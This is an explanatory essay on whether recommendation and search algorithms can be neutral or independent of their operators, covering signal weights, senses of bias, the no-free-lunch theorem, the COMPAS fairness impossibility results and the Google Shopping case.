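# Can Recommendation Algorithms Be Independent of Their Operators, and What Could "Neutral AI" Mean?

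## Recommendation algorithms, their operators, and the meanings of bias and neutrality

A recommendation algorithm selects and orders items for a user, such as posts, videos, songs, news stories or products, usually by predicting what the user will do with them. Recommenders fill social network feeds, choose the next video on YouTube and suggest purchases in online shops. A search engine responds to words the user types, whereas a recommender can suggest items without a request. Modern recommenders date from the 1990s. In 1994 Paul Resnick and colleagues presented GroupLens, which used other readers' ratings to predict how much a reader would like a news article, on the assumption that people who had agreed in the past would agree again. Engineers call this method collaborative filtering, and many systems still use it.

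The operator of a recommendation algorithm is the organisation that runs it and can change it. The operator may differ from the owner, the original developer and the firm whose servers host the software. Critics often suspect operators of skewing results towards their own politics or profits, and operators often reply that their systems are neutral. *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023) quotes a Facebook product director who answered accusations of political bias in 2016 by saying that the company was "not interested in adding our point of view". Whether a feed can be neutral depends on how it works and on what neutrality means.

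### How a recommender works

Most commercial recommenders follow a similar design, which Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2024) reconstructed in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* from public documents and their own experience at several platforms. The design starts with a pool of items, which a news organisation may produce itself, a music service gets from publishers, and a social network gets from its users. Moderators and moderation software remove items that break the operator's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough procedure called candidate generation cuts the pool from as many as billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit the user. Further filters can remove posts the user has already seen or accounts the user has blocked.

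A slower model then takes each remaining candidate and estimates how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, share it or watch it to the end. These estimates depend on the model parameters, the numbers inside the model that training sets. A formula combines them into a single score:

score = sum of (signal weight × predicted probability of action)

The formula multiplies the model's prediction for each action by a number called a signal weight, then adds up the results. Many systems add other terms, such as one for the credibility of a source. The system sorts the candidates by score, often reorders the top of the list so that one topic does not fill the screen, and shows the result. It logs what the user does next, and engineers use the log to retrain the model.

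Using clicks and likes to update the parameters can strengthen existing biases, according to *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018). An item near the top gets clicks partly because of its position, but the system then treats those clicks as evidence of its appeal.

A small example shows how much the signal weights matter. Suppose the model has scored two posts, P and Q, for the same user.

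| Post | Probability of a like | Probability of a reply | Score, both weights 1 | Score, like weight 1 and reply weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Q | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.54 |

With equal weights P comes first. With the heavier weight on replies Q does, by a wide margin. The predictions are the same in both cases, and so are the user, the posts and the model parameters. The operator changed one number. At a reply weight of 2 the posts tie at 0.14, and at anything higher Q wins. No gain in the accuracy of the predictions could tell the operator which side of 2 to choose, because the weight expresses how much a reply is worth compared with a like. (X, formerly Twitter, has published ranking code with a formula of this kind.)

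### The means of control

Signal weights are only one of the ways an operator can change results, any of which could put Q above P.

| Means of control | How it could put Q above P |
|---|---|
| Data | Engineers retrain the model on a week of heated argument, and the predicted replies to Q go up. |
| Objective | The operator trains the model to predict which posts users will call worth their time, and Q does better on that. |
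| Signal weights | The operator raises the weight of a reply from 1 to 10. |
| Candidate pool | The operator limits candidates to accounts the user follows, and P's author is not one of them. |
| Filters | A new rule excludes posts with outside links, and P has one. |
| Overrides | An employee adds a fixed bonus to everything Q's author posts. |
| Interface defaults | The app opens on a time-ordered feed, newest first, and Q is newer. |
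| Updates | The operator releases a new version overnight with any of these changes in it. |

Only the override looks like favouritism. The other changes are ordinary engineering, but they introduce values even when nobody intends to favour anyone.

Collaborative filtering is trained on past ratings, so it cannot recommend a new item that nobody has rated, which engineers call the cold-start problem. It also recommends popular items more often than users' tastes warrant, because those items have the most ratings. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, a philosophical analysis of algorithmic bias, Stinson (2025) points out that both effects steer users towards what is already popular. Works made for a minority audience can then stay hard to find, even for the people who would choose them.

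Values are more visible in the objective, the quantity that the operator sets a system to maximise. YouTube's engineers optimised its recommendations for engagement, meaning measurable activity such as clicks and viewing time. They could have aimed at users' satisfaction or the reputation of sources, and in Stinson's view their choice put advertising revenue ahead of the needs of users and society. Stinson also mentions the charge that this objective led viewers to ever more radical videos, which is harder to establish. Stray and colleagues reviewed the research and found that recommenders do shift what people see towards content that draws engagement, but that most studies were too weakly designed to show whether they radicalise anyone.

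There is better evidence that engagement and preference diverge. According to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected for them. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced angry and partisan content, but it may also have reinforced echo chambers. An operator that aims only to avoid harm still has to choose an objective for ranking. In the 2022 version of their paper, Stray and colleagues observe that a rule against false news gives no guidance on which true news to show.

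A design choice can favour one group over another even when it seems purely administrative. Stinson recounts that in the 2020/21 school year, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, so classes at the end of the alphabet had no teachers at first. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, the overwhelming majority of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late.

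### What people mean by bias

Many computer scientists resist the idea that an algorithm itself can be biased. In June 2020, a tool for sharpening blurred photographs turned a recognisable photograph of Barack Obama into an image of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, attributed the result to training pictures that mostly showed white people, and said that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. On this view, the remedy is better data. Stinson replies that the Toronto rule had no faulty dataset to repair, and that changing its data would have meant renaming the children.

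A more technical example supports the same conclusion. A standard method called k-means sorts data points into a chosen number of clusters by placing the cluster centres so that the total distance from points to centres is as small as possible. When it is set to find two clusters in data with a large, spread-out group and a small group some way off, it puts both centres inside the large group and none in the small one. Ghadiri and colleagues changed the objective slightly and got one centre for each group from the same data.

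Part of the disagreement is over the word "bias", which has at least three senses. Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that lead a learner to prefer one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well. GroupLens, for example, assumed that past agreement predicts future agreement. Nobody need object to this kind of bias, because there is a mathematical proof that learning requires some assumptions.

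Statistical bias is a systematic gap between an estimate and the truth. If surveyors measure an average height of 210 cm in a population whose real average is 170 cm, perhaps because they pinned the sign-up sheet too high for shorter people to reach, their result has a bias of 40 cm. The popularity effect in collaborative filtering is a statistical bias, and Stinson notes that its existence is uncontroversial among specialists.

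In its moral or political sense, bias means that a system unfairly favours some people or some views. Political slant, the measurable part of this, is a systematic tendency of a system's output to favour one political side on a stated test. Statistical bias often leads to moral bias, but either can occur without the other. A model with the best possible average accuracy may reach that average by serving the majority well and a minority badly. A lopsided result may also treat nobody unfairly. Stinson once supervised an exam in a hall that held the last alphabetical section of a large course, where all but one of the roughly 80 students with surnames in Z were Asian, but they had the same desks and lighting as everyone else.

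Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) classifies bias in the moral sense by its three sources, and scholars still use the classification. Pre-existing bias comes from society or the designers and exists before the system does. If users already click less on music by women, for example, a recommender that learns from those clicks reproduces that pattern. Technical bias arises from the design itself, for example when a small screen shows only the first few options or when a formula captures a vague concept badly. Emergent bias appears once the system is in use, when the users or their needs differ from those the designers expected. A feed designed for holiday photographs might become biased in this way when people start to rely on it for news.

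A single case can fit more than one of these categories. Stinson's example is Street Bump, an app that detected bumps during car journeys and reported them so that a city could direct road repairs. Wealthier districts had more smartphones and so sent more reports. One could attribute this bias to prior inequality, to reliance on a particular device, or to a mismatch between expected and actual users, so the case could belong to any of the three categories. Stinson therefore proposes asking separately where in a system a bias lies and who, if anyone, is to blame for it. The distinction matters for operators because they can run a biased system in good faith.

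### Two kinds of neutrality

Neutrality, the supposed opposite of bias, also has several meanings. In the aim-relative sense, a system is neutral only if no value outside its stated aim affects what it does. Phillips-Brown, who formulated this definition, gives the example of a government agency legally required to distribute vaccines so as to save the most lives. If the agency withholds doses from provinces governed by a rival party, it is no longer neutral, because it is acting on a political value instead of that aim.

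Neutrality in this sense is a descriptive term, unlike fairness, which is a judgement of the system. The test takes the aim as given, so a feed with the declared aim of maximising advertising revenue would pass by ranking only for revenue. A search engine that aims at relevance but refuses to return images of child abuse would fail, because another value overrides its aim, and Phillips-Brown thinks it is right to refuse.

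A system has neutrality of outcome if its effects do not favour any of the parties compared. The idea predates recommendation algorithms, and Patten (2012) discusses it for states in *Liberal Neutrality*. A state violates it when a policy makes one way of life more successful than its rivals, relative to some baseline, and nothing offsets the advantage. Patten considers this standard too strict, since almost every policy fails it. For example, suppose a town opens a field to all team sports on equal terms, and softball players vastly outnumber cricketers. Softball flourishes, but there are too few cricketers to play a match. Patten would have states treat rival ways of life equally and accept that some will do better than others.

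For feeds, the hard part is choosing a baseline. To judge whether a feed favours a party, an auditor must first decide whether to compare the reach of the party's posts with their reach in a time-ordered feed, with the reach of the rival party's posts, or with the party's share of the vote. The same feed can pass or fail depending on that choice.

A system can also meet one standard of neutrality and not the other. Phillips-Brown imagines a search engine whose operator has no political motive but gives heavy weight to how widely people discuss a topic. Pages about a little-known party rank low, and the party stays little known. The party has a legitimate grievance, because the operator could just as well have chosen a lighter weight. In the opposite case, an operator whose feed is supposed to show people what interests them adjusts the scores until two parties get equal exposure. The outcome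 is now even, but the operator reached it by applying political balance, a value outside the feed's stated aim.

### Four kinds of independence

A system's independence depends on who has power over it and what form that power takes. One party may own the system while another controls it from day to day by setting the weights, writing the filters and releasing the updates. For example, a broadcaster might own its recommender outright and leave all of these tasks to a contractor.

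A further question is whose objective the system serves. *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges* (Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, 2020) notes that a machine cannot carry out the task "find good items" until somebody specifies what the options are, what counts as a good recommendation and how to evaluate performance. Users, providers and administrators stand to gain differently from these choices. Stray and colleagues report that at most companies, product teams choose the metrics. By contrast, editors at Sweden's public broadcaster rate each story for importance and public service value, and in a project that matched surplus supermarket food with volunteer drivers and food banks, representatives of the groups involved helped define the ranking function. Even so, Stray and colleagues point out that every recommender must be useful to its operator by some measure, though not necessarily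 a financial one. A system that somebody pays to run is therefore unlikely to be completely independent of its operator's purposes, though some operators' purposes match their users' more closely than others' do.

The most demanding test is whether the results would change if the operator's interests did. Edelson argues in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* that social media companies' business models drive the decisions of the people who design their feeds. If so, a company that began to earn more from replies than from likes would soon raise the weight on replies, and Q would overtake P. A system can fail this test even if its operator has never interfered with a result, because the test concerns what the operator could do and would have reason to do. A system passes only if something, such as a law, a contract or a technical arrangement, puts the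 weights out of the operator's reach.

None of these kinds of independence guarantees neutrality. Nobody at the Toronto school boards stood to gain from the alphabet, and no change in anyone's interests would have altered the order of the letters, yet the pupils at the end of it lost two weeks of school. A dependent system can also be even-handed. A company that sells advertising to two rival parties may take great care to give both the same exposure for as long as both keep buying, because it needs the revenue from both. An auditor who compared the parties' exposure during that time would find no political slant.

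## What mathematics says about learning without bias

A system that learns from examples must make predictions about new cases, and the examples alone do not determine what it should predict. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out the problem in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980). By bias he meant any basis, beyond fit with the examples, for preferring one rule to another, which engineers now call inductive bias. A learner without it would have to keep every rule that fits the examples. For each such rule that labels a new case "yes", another fits equally well and labels it "no". The learner could therefore repeat the labels in its examples but would have no grounds for labelling anything else.

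### A learner with no assumptions

Suppose a small recommender describes each video by three yes/no features: whether the user follows the account, whether the video is short, and whether it is about the news. These features allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of video, and the system has records for five of them. Of those five, the user finished all three from followed accounts and abandoned both from other accounts. The system must predict what the user will do with the remaining three kinds.

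The user may or may not finish each of those three kinds of video, so 8 labelings fit the records. The table compares two learners across all 8. The first predicts that the user finishes only videos from followed accounts. The second also matches the records but predicts the opposite of the first for every unseen kind.

| Followed account, long, not news | Other account, short, not news | Other account, long, news | Correct predictions, follow rule | Correct predictions, opposite rule |
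|---|---|---|---|---|
| finishes | finishes | finishes | 1 | 2 |
| finishes | finishes | abandons | 2 | 1 |
| finishes | abandons | finishes | 2 | 1 |
| finishes | abandons | abandons | 3 | 0 |
| abandons | finishes | finishes | 0 | 3 |
| abandons | finishes | abandons | 1 | 2 |
| abandons | abandons | finishes | 1 | 2 |
| abandons | abandons | abandons | 2 | 1 |

Each learner makes 12 correct predictions out of 24, an average of 1.5 out of 3 per labeling. Any other learner would do the same, because a prediction about an unseen kind of video is correct under four of the eight labelings.

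Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general version, now known as the no-free-lunch theorem. Loosely speaking, for any two learning algorithms, there are as many possible truths on which the first makes fewer errors on cases outside the training data as there are on which the second does. Engineers often choose between algorithms by cross-validation, which means testing each one on data held back from training and keeping the most accurate. The theorem implies that, averaged over all possible truths, keeping the least accurate one works just as well.

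### Why some assumptions work better than others

The usual reply is that the average weights every possible labeling equally, and almost all labelings have no pattern. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes this precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs given data. Of all strings of a given length, at most one in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself. Real datasets are far more compressible than that. When the researchers used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real tabular and image datasets, most sets of labels shrank well below the size that random labels would need.

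Neural networks also favour simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged them as pictures, and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. Although the tables had no visual structure, the researchers derived mathematical guarantees that accounted for most of the networks' accuracy on new cases. The language model GPT-3 gave higher probability to number sequences that a short formula could generate, and even language models with random, untrained parameters did the same. In the video example, a learner of this kind would choose the follow rule, because only one of the eight labelings fits a single-feature rule.

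Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that real problems need not be uniformly random. He describes the uniform average as a tool for comparing algorithms, not a description of the world. But he argues that knowing the world is non-uniform does not tell anyone which algorithm to use. An algorithm does well to the extent that its assumptions match the problems it is applied to, and a preference for simplicity is one such assumption. The dispute is narrower than it looks, because Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence for a particular assumption and do not claim that learning can work without one.

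How simple a rule is also depends on the language used to describe it. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that changing the reference machine that runs the programs changes their lengths by at most a constant. That constant hardly matters for a million labels, but it could easily decide between rules that differ on only three.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) question the premise that a learning algorithm works from data alone. They argue that many standard algorithms also need a model each time someone uses them, which restricts or ranks the possible rules. The bias lies in that model, and one can justify the algorithm as a good way to learn if the model suits the problem. The source of the assumptions is then easier to identify, because in practice an engineer picks the model.

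Every learner that generalises therefore has inductive bias, but this does not mean that it must have a political slant or treat anyone unfairly. Suppose the records also included the party of each video's author. A rule that ignored party would go beyond the evidence just as much as a rule that favoured one party, and a learner that preferred the rule ignoring party would have an inductive bias towards treating the parties alike. The theorem is about the number of correct and incorrect predictions, regardless of whom they help. Separate results deal with unfairness between groups, and most of the modern work on such unfairness began with a dispute about criminal justice.

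### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It produces a score from 1 to 10 based on a questionnaire that covers matters such as prior arrests, employment and housing, but not race. In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica accused it of bias against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with defendants' records over the following two years, and counted anyone who scored 5 or more as flagged for higher risk. The percentages below come from its published counts.

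| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share with a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged, among those without a new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Share not flagged, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| Share with a new arrest, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely to have gone unflagged. Northpointe, the developer, pointed to the last row of the table, which shows that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups. Other researchers found that Black and white defendants with the same score also reoffended at roughly the same rate.

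Some critics objected to ProPublica's cut-off, but the imbalance persists at a higher one. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that an error in assembling the dataset raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes how reliable a flag is but has little effect on the two error rates central to the accusation.

### Why the error rates could not match

Both sides had their arithmetic right, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how their figures are connected. Her formula uses four quantities, each of which describes one group:

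- p, the base rate, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. Out of every 100 flags, 100 × PPV are correct and the rest are false, so the number of false flags is the number of correct flags multiplied by (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing the false flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

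FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. For example, a tool might have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people each. In group A, where the base rate is 0.5, it correctly flags 400 of the 500 reoffenders and wrongly flags 100 of the 500 others, a false positive rate of 0.20. In group B, where the base rate is 0.2, it correctly flags 160 of the 200 reoffenders and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 others, a false positive rate of 0.05. Non-reoffenders are therefore four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

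The designer can remove this gap, but only by opening another.

| What the designer equalises | Group A (base rate 0.5) | Group B (base rate 0.2) | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV 0.8 and FNR 0.2 | FPR 0.20 | FPR 0.05 | Risk of a false flag |
| FPR 0.20 and FNR 0.2 | PPV 0.8 | PPV 0.5 | Reliability of a flag |
| PPV 0.8 and FPR 0.05 | FNR 0.8 | FNR 0.2 | Share of reoffenders missed |

With the second option, half of the flags in group B are false. With the third, the tool misses four out of five reoffenders in group A.

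The formula also shows how much of the COMPAS gap comes from the base rates. Suppose the tool had the same PPV and FNR for white defendants as for Black defendants. The false positive rate for white defendants would then have been about 27%, compared with 45% for Black defendants. The difference in base rates alone would produce a gap of about 17 percentage points, compared with the 21 that ProPublica found.

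But the base rates themselves are open to question, because ProPublica counted new arrests, and not everyone who commits a crime is arrested. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the difference in base rates partly reflects policing. A score that predicts arrests equally well for both groups would then bring the effects of that policing into court.

### The same conflict for scores

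Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a flag. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of 0.3, 30% turn out to reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
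- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold only if the groups' base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its reoffenders and y the average score of its non-reoffenders. In a calibrated group, the average score of all members equals the base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)y = p(1 − x). If two groups share the same x and y but have different values of p, the equation can hold for both only when x = 1 and y = 0, meaning every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. If the base rates are equal, scores can meet all three conditions without being useful. For example, giving everyone the base rate as a score meets them but doesn't help a judge tell individuals apart.

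The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to human judges as well as to software. Researchers had found similar conflicts long before COMPAS. In the 1960s and 1970s, several proposed definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests and showed that the definitions could not all be met at once. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) recount this history and extend the problem to any finite list of criteria, which typically compare the average of some quantity in two groups. If the groups' data differ at all, a tool can satisfy every criterion on a list and still violate one that is not on it, even when base rates are equal. However, the conclusion that no list can certify fairness also assumes that any difference between the groups could count as unfairness.

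### Whether fairness requires every measure

The philosopher Brian Hedden rejects that assumption in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. In his main example, each person receives a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. An algorithm reads the label, reports it as the person's score, and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. No method could predict better, and the algorithm ignores the room, so Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair.

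Suppose that 12 people in room A have coins with a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 0.125 chance, while in room B 10 have coins with a 0.6 chance and 10 have coins with a 0.4 chance. If heads come up in exactly these proportions, each room has 10 heads among its 20 people, so the base rates are equal. Yet the algorithm's false positive rate is 0.3 in room A and 0.4 in room B, its false negative rates are 0.1 and 0.4, and its positive predictive values are 0.75 and 0.6. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to even, which makes them harder to predict. Of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden examines, the algorithm violates all except calibration within groups.

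If he is right, the theorems show less than they appear to. Two of the three conditions in the theorem about scores would not be requirements of fairness, so a score could fail them and still be fair. His argument counts against ProPublica's use of error rates to measure fairness, which *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) also rejects. It counts equally against Northpointe's defence, because the reliability of a flag is among the ten criteria that the fair algorithm violates.

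Hedden grants that a failed criterion can still be evidence that something is wrong, and that a fair prediction can feed an unfair decision. He also acknowledges that rooms have no history of oppression and do not shape what people are like. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply she wrote with three colleagues, which holds that morally different types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. The coin example leaves out much of what makes COMPAS controversial. Each coin is labelled with its true probability, but a defendant has no such label, so a risk tool must estimate the probability from other people's records, and somebody has to decide which facts about the defendant it may use. The example shows convincingly that unequal error rates do not prove unfairness, but it is much weaker support for the view that they are harmless in a courtroom.

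### How large the conflict is in practice

One can also accept the criteria but question whether they need to hold exactly. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of error rates, in whole percentages, that satisfy Chouldechova's formula while keeping FPR, FNR and PPV close together in two groups. Across all pairs of base rates, they found 3,640 combinations with no difference allowed and 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations remained as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart.

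They then searched five real datasets for selections of people that met all three standards approximately. For loan defaults in Taiwan, where the base rates were 21% for women and 24% for men, they found suitable selections of every size they tried. They found none for a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones. They also found none for a Ukrainian language exam, even though the rates were closer, at 4% for girls and 11% for boys, because the first factor in the formula, p/(1 − p), is almost three times as large for the boys. The search used the actual outcomes, so it can show that a suitable selection exists, but a real model would have to find one without knowing the outcomes in advance.

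The same tolerance can be applied to the Broward County figures. If the results for white defendants stay at a PPV of 0.59, an FNR of 0.48 and an FPR of 0.23, the formula allows values of 0.64, 0.53 and 0.28 for Black defendants, each within 5 points. But the tool would then miss 53% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%, and reaching those values would probably require a higher cut-off for Black defendants than for white ones, which many people would regard as unfair in itself. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) examined pretrial release in the same county and found that the trade-off between public safety and common fairness standards can be large in practice. A tolerance of a few points reduces the conflict, sometimes greatly, depending on the base rates and the tool's accuracy.

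Even with better methods, a court would still have to choose between equal error rates and equally reliable decisions when base rates differ between groups. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) combines calibrated scores with equal error rates in the yes/no decisions that follow from them, so those decisions cannot also be equally reliable in both groups. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) also starts from calibrated scores but makes the decisions equally reliable, so their error rates have to be unequal.

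The proofs do not settle that question, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend an answer. The answer depends largely on how the score is used. If a judge detains people with high scores, a false positive may keep an innocent person in jail for months. Chouldechova notes that some agencies use risk scores to decide who should receive help, and in those cases the person wronged is more likely to be someone the tool overlooks.

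Operators of recommendation algorithms face a similar choice when they predict which users want to see an advertisement. Kleinberg and colleagues mention adverts for professional football, which has more male viewers than female ones. Calibration would make a predicted chance of interest equally trustworthy for men and women, which an advertiser paying for clicks needs. Balance for the positive class would give interested women the same average score as interested men. As long as interest in football differs between the sexes and prediction is imperfect, the operator cannot fully satisfy calibration and both balance conditions, and has to decide which matters most.

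## Google Search and ranking by relevance alone

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the US Congress in 2018 that the company delivers search results "in a neutral way", using what it can assess as the most relevant information. He was claiming aim-relative neutrality, meaning that Google ranks pages only by relevance. Search is a good test of this kind of claim because people broadly agree that a search engine should return relevant pages, whereas they disagree about what a social feed is for. Google's best-known critics accepted the same standard and accused the company of failing to meet it.

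### Foundem and the Google Shopping case

Adam and Shivaun Raff started Foundem, a British price-comparison site, in 2005. On 26 June 2006 Google changed its search algorithm, and foundem.com fell from the top three results to positions in the 70s. It never recovered the lost traffic. The site stayed near the top of Yahoo's and Microsoft's results, which Phillips-Brown takes as a sign that its quality had not declined. In December 2009 Adam Raff wrote in the New York Times that Google had in effect made Foundem disappear from the internet. He called on the government to adopt "search neutrality", as the law professor James Grimmelmann recounts in *Speech Engines*. The Raffs' campaign defined this as the principle that a search engine should have no editorial policy except to rank by relevance.

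The European Commission opened antitrust proceedings against Google in November 2010 after complaints from European and American competitors. According to SCC Online, several attempts to settle the case through commitments from Google failed. In June 2017, the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion and gave the company 90 days to end the conduct (European Commission, *Antitrust*, 2017). Google had put its own shopping results in a prominent box near the top of the page, and its algorithms demoted rival comparison services but never its own. The Commission found that even the highest-placed rival appeared, on average, only on the fourth page of results.

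Google appealed twice. The General Court essentially upheld the decision in November 2021 (Heimann, *The End of the Google Shopping Saga*, 2024). The judges observed that rivals' results could never get the same treatment as Google's, however relevant they were, because Google kept the box and its pictures for its own service. The EU's highest court dismissed the final appeal on 10 September 2024 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion*, 2024). According to Mondaq's *The CJEU confirms Google Shopping*, the court did not regard self-preferencing, the practice of favouring one's own services, as a general breach of fair competition, but found that Google's conduct was discriminatory.

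None of these rulings explains what happened to Foundem in 2006, because the Commission found Google dominant only from 2008. Foundem's owners had also sued Google in London in 2012. They later tried to add a claim that Google had used a feature called the Product OneBox to promote its own shopping service between 2006 and 2008, but the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Infederation Ltd v Google Inc and Others* records that the claim came too late. The two sides then settled on confidential terms, and the Tribunal's *Consent Order (Withdrawal)* (2026) dismissed the case on 27 July 2026 without a ruling on why Google demoted the site. The results on Yahoo and Microsoft are suggestive, but they cannot show a motive, because two honestly run search engines may rank the same page differently.

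### Why relevance does not fix the order

A search engine that puts its operator's shopping pages above more relevant ones plainly fails Phillips-Brown's test. He also makes a much bolder claim, that every search engine fails it. His argument runs as follows:

1. A search engine is neutral only if no value other than relevance plays a role in how it ranks pages.
2. Relevance has several dimensions, and one page can do better than another on some and worse on others.
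3. For at least some searches, no weighting of these dimensions is the correct one.
4. Some pairs of pages are therefore incomparable: neither is more relevant overall, and they are not equally relevant either.
5. The search engine must still put one of them first, so a value other than relevance has to settle the order.

The first premise depends on what a search engine is for, by which Phillips-Brown means its conceptual aim, the task that makes it a search engine. This may differ from what its owner wants from it. For example, many photocopiers are designed not to copy banknotes. They are still photocopiers, but they do not copy neutrally. Similarly, Google could not become neutral by adding profit to its list of goals, because making a profit is not part of the task of searching.

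Phillips-Brown illustrates the later premises with a search for "hurricane". One detailed page covers how hurricanes form, forest fires, and the unremarkable Hurricane Hortense. A brief page covers Hurricane Katrina and tornadoes. He names four dimensions for comparing them: aboutness, salience (how prominent a subject is), similarity and informativeness. Some invented scores out of ten show how the pages' order depends on the weight given to each dimension.

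| Dimension | Detailed page | Brief page |
|---|---|---|
| Aboutness: how directly it deals with hurricanes | 8 | 8 |
| Salience: how prominent its examples are | 2 | 9 |
| Similarity: how close its other disasters are to hurricanes | 3 | 7 |
| Informativeness: how much it tells the reader | 9 | 3 |
| Total with equal weights | 22 | 27 |
| Total with double weight on informativeness | 31 | 30 |

An engineer who wants to rank only by relevance still has to choose between the last two rows. Better measurement of the four dimensions would not settle that choice, for the same reason that better predictions could not settle how much a social network should value a reply compared with a like.

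Some philosophers reject the third premise. Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl argued in *The Case for Comparability* (2023) that such comparisons always have an answer, even if it is vague or unknown. If they are right, an engineer who picks the wrong weights has made a mistake about relevance but has not necessarily brought in another value. The engineer still couldn't look up the right answer, and would have to decide which mistakes to risk. Phillips-Brown's argument requires only that some pages be incomparable. He accepts that many can be compared. For example, in a search for LeBron James, pages about the basketball player are more relevant than Phillips-Brown's own professional website on every dimension.

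### Purposes, lotteries and user-set weights

One objection is that the searcher's purpose supplies the missing weights. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. The priest wanted to know about Sutton's character, but Sutton answered as if he had been asked where to find cash. People who type the priest's question into a search engine need different pages depending on which of these they want to know, and that purpose may fully determine which pages are most relevant.

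Phillips-Brown accepts this for some searches but not for all. A child who is curious about hurricanes has no particular aspect in mind, so her purpose does not determine whether detail matters more than fame. The reply is convincing, but it narrows the argument, which does not rule out a neutral ranking when a person has a definite purpose, such as typing a company's name to find its website. However, the operator often cannot tell what a person's purpose is. If the priest and the robber type the same words, any fixed order of results will suit one of them better, and the operator has to decide whose needs come first.

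A second objection is that the operator could choose the weights at random. Phillips-Brown answers with the example of a newspaper that can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws among the candidates, each has a one-in-six chance, but the Republicans together are twice as likely to get the interview as the Democrats. If it first draws a party and then a candidate from that party, the parties have equal chances, but each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican only one in eight. Before the lottery begins, somebody must decide what to draw from. A random draw can usefully keep the operator from favouring a particular page, but it is neutral only with respect to the categories the operator chose.

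Letting users set the weights is more promising, though Phillips-Brown does not discuss it. Sliders for detail and fame would turn a vague purpose into a specific one, and he grants that a specific enough purpose can determine the ranking. For users with firm preferences, the operator's values would no longer decide which of the two hurricane pages ranks higher. The operator would still choose which sliders to offer, how to measure what they control, and where they start. The curious child, who has no preference to enter, would probably leave them there.

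### The dispute over value-free science

Phillips-Brown modelled his argument on an older one about science. According to the value-free ideal, scientists may let moral or political values guide their choice of what to study, but not their judgement of what the evidence shows. The philosopher Richard Rudner attacked this ideal in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide how much evidence is enough. Rudner argued that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

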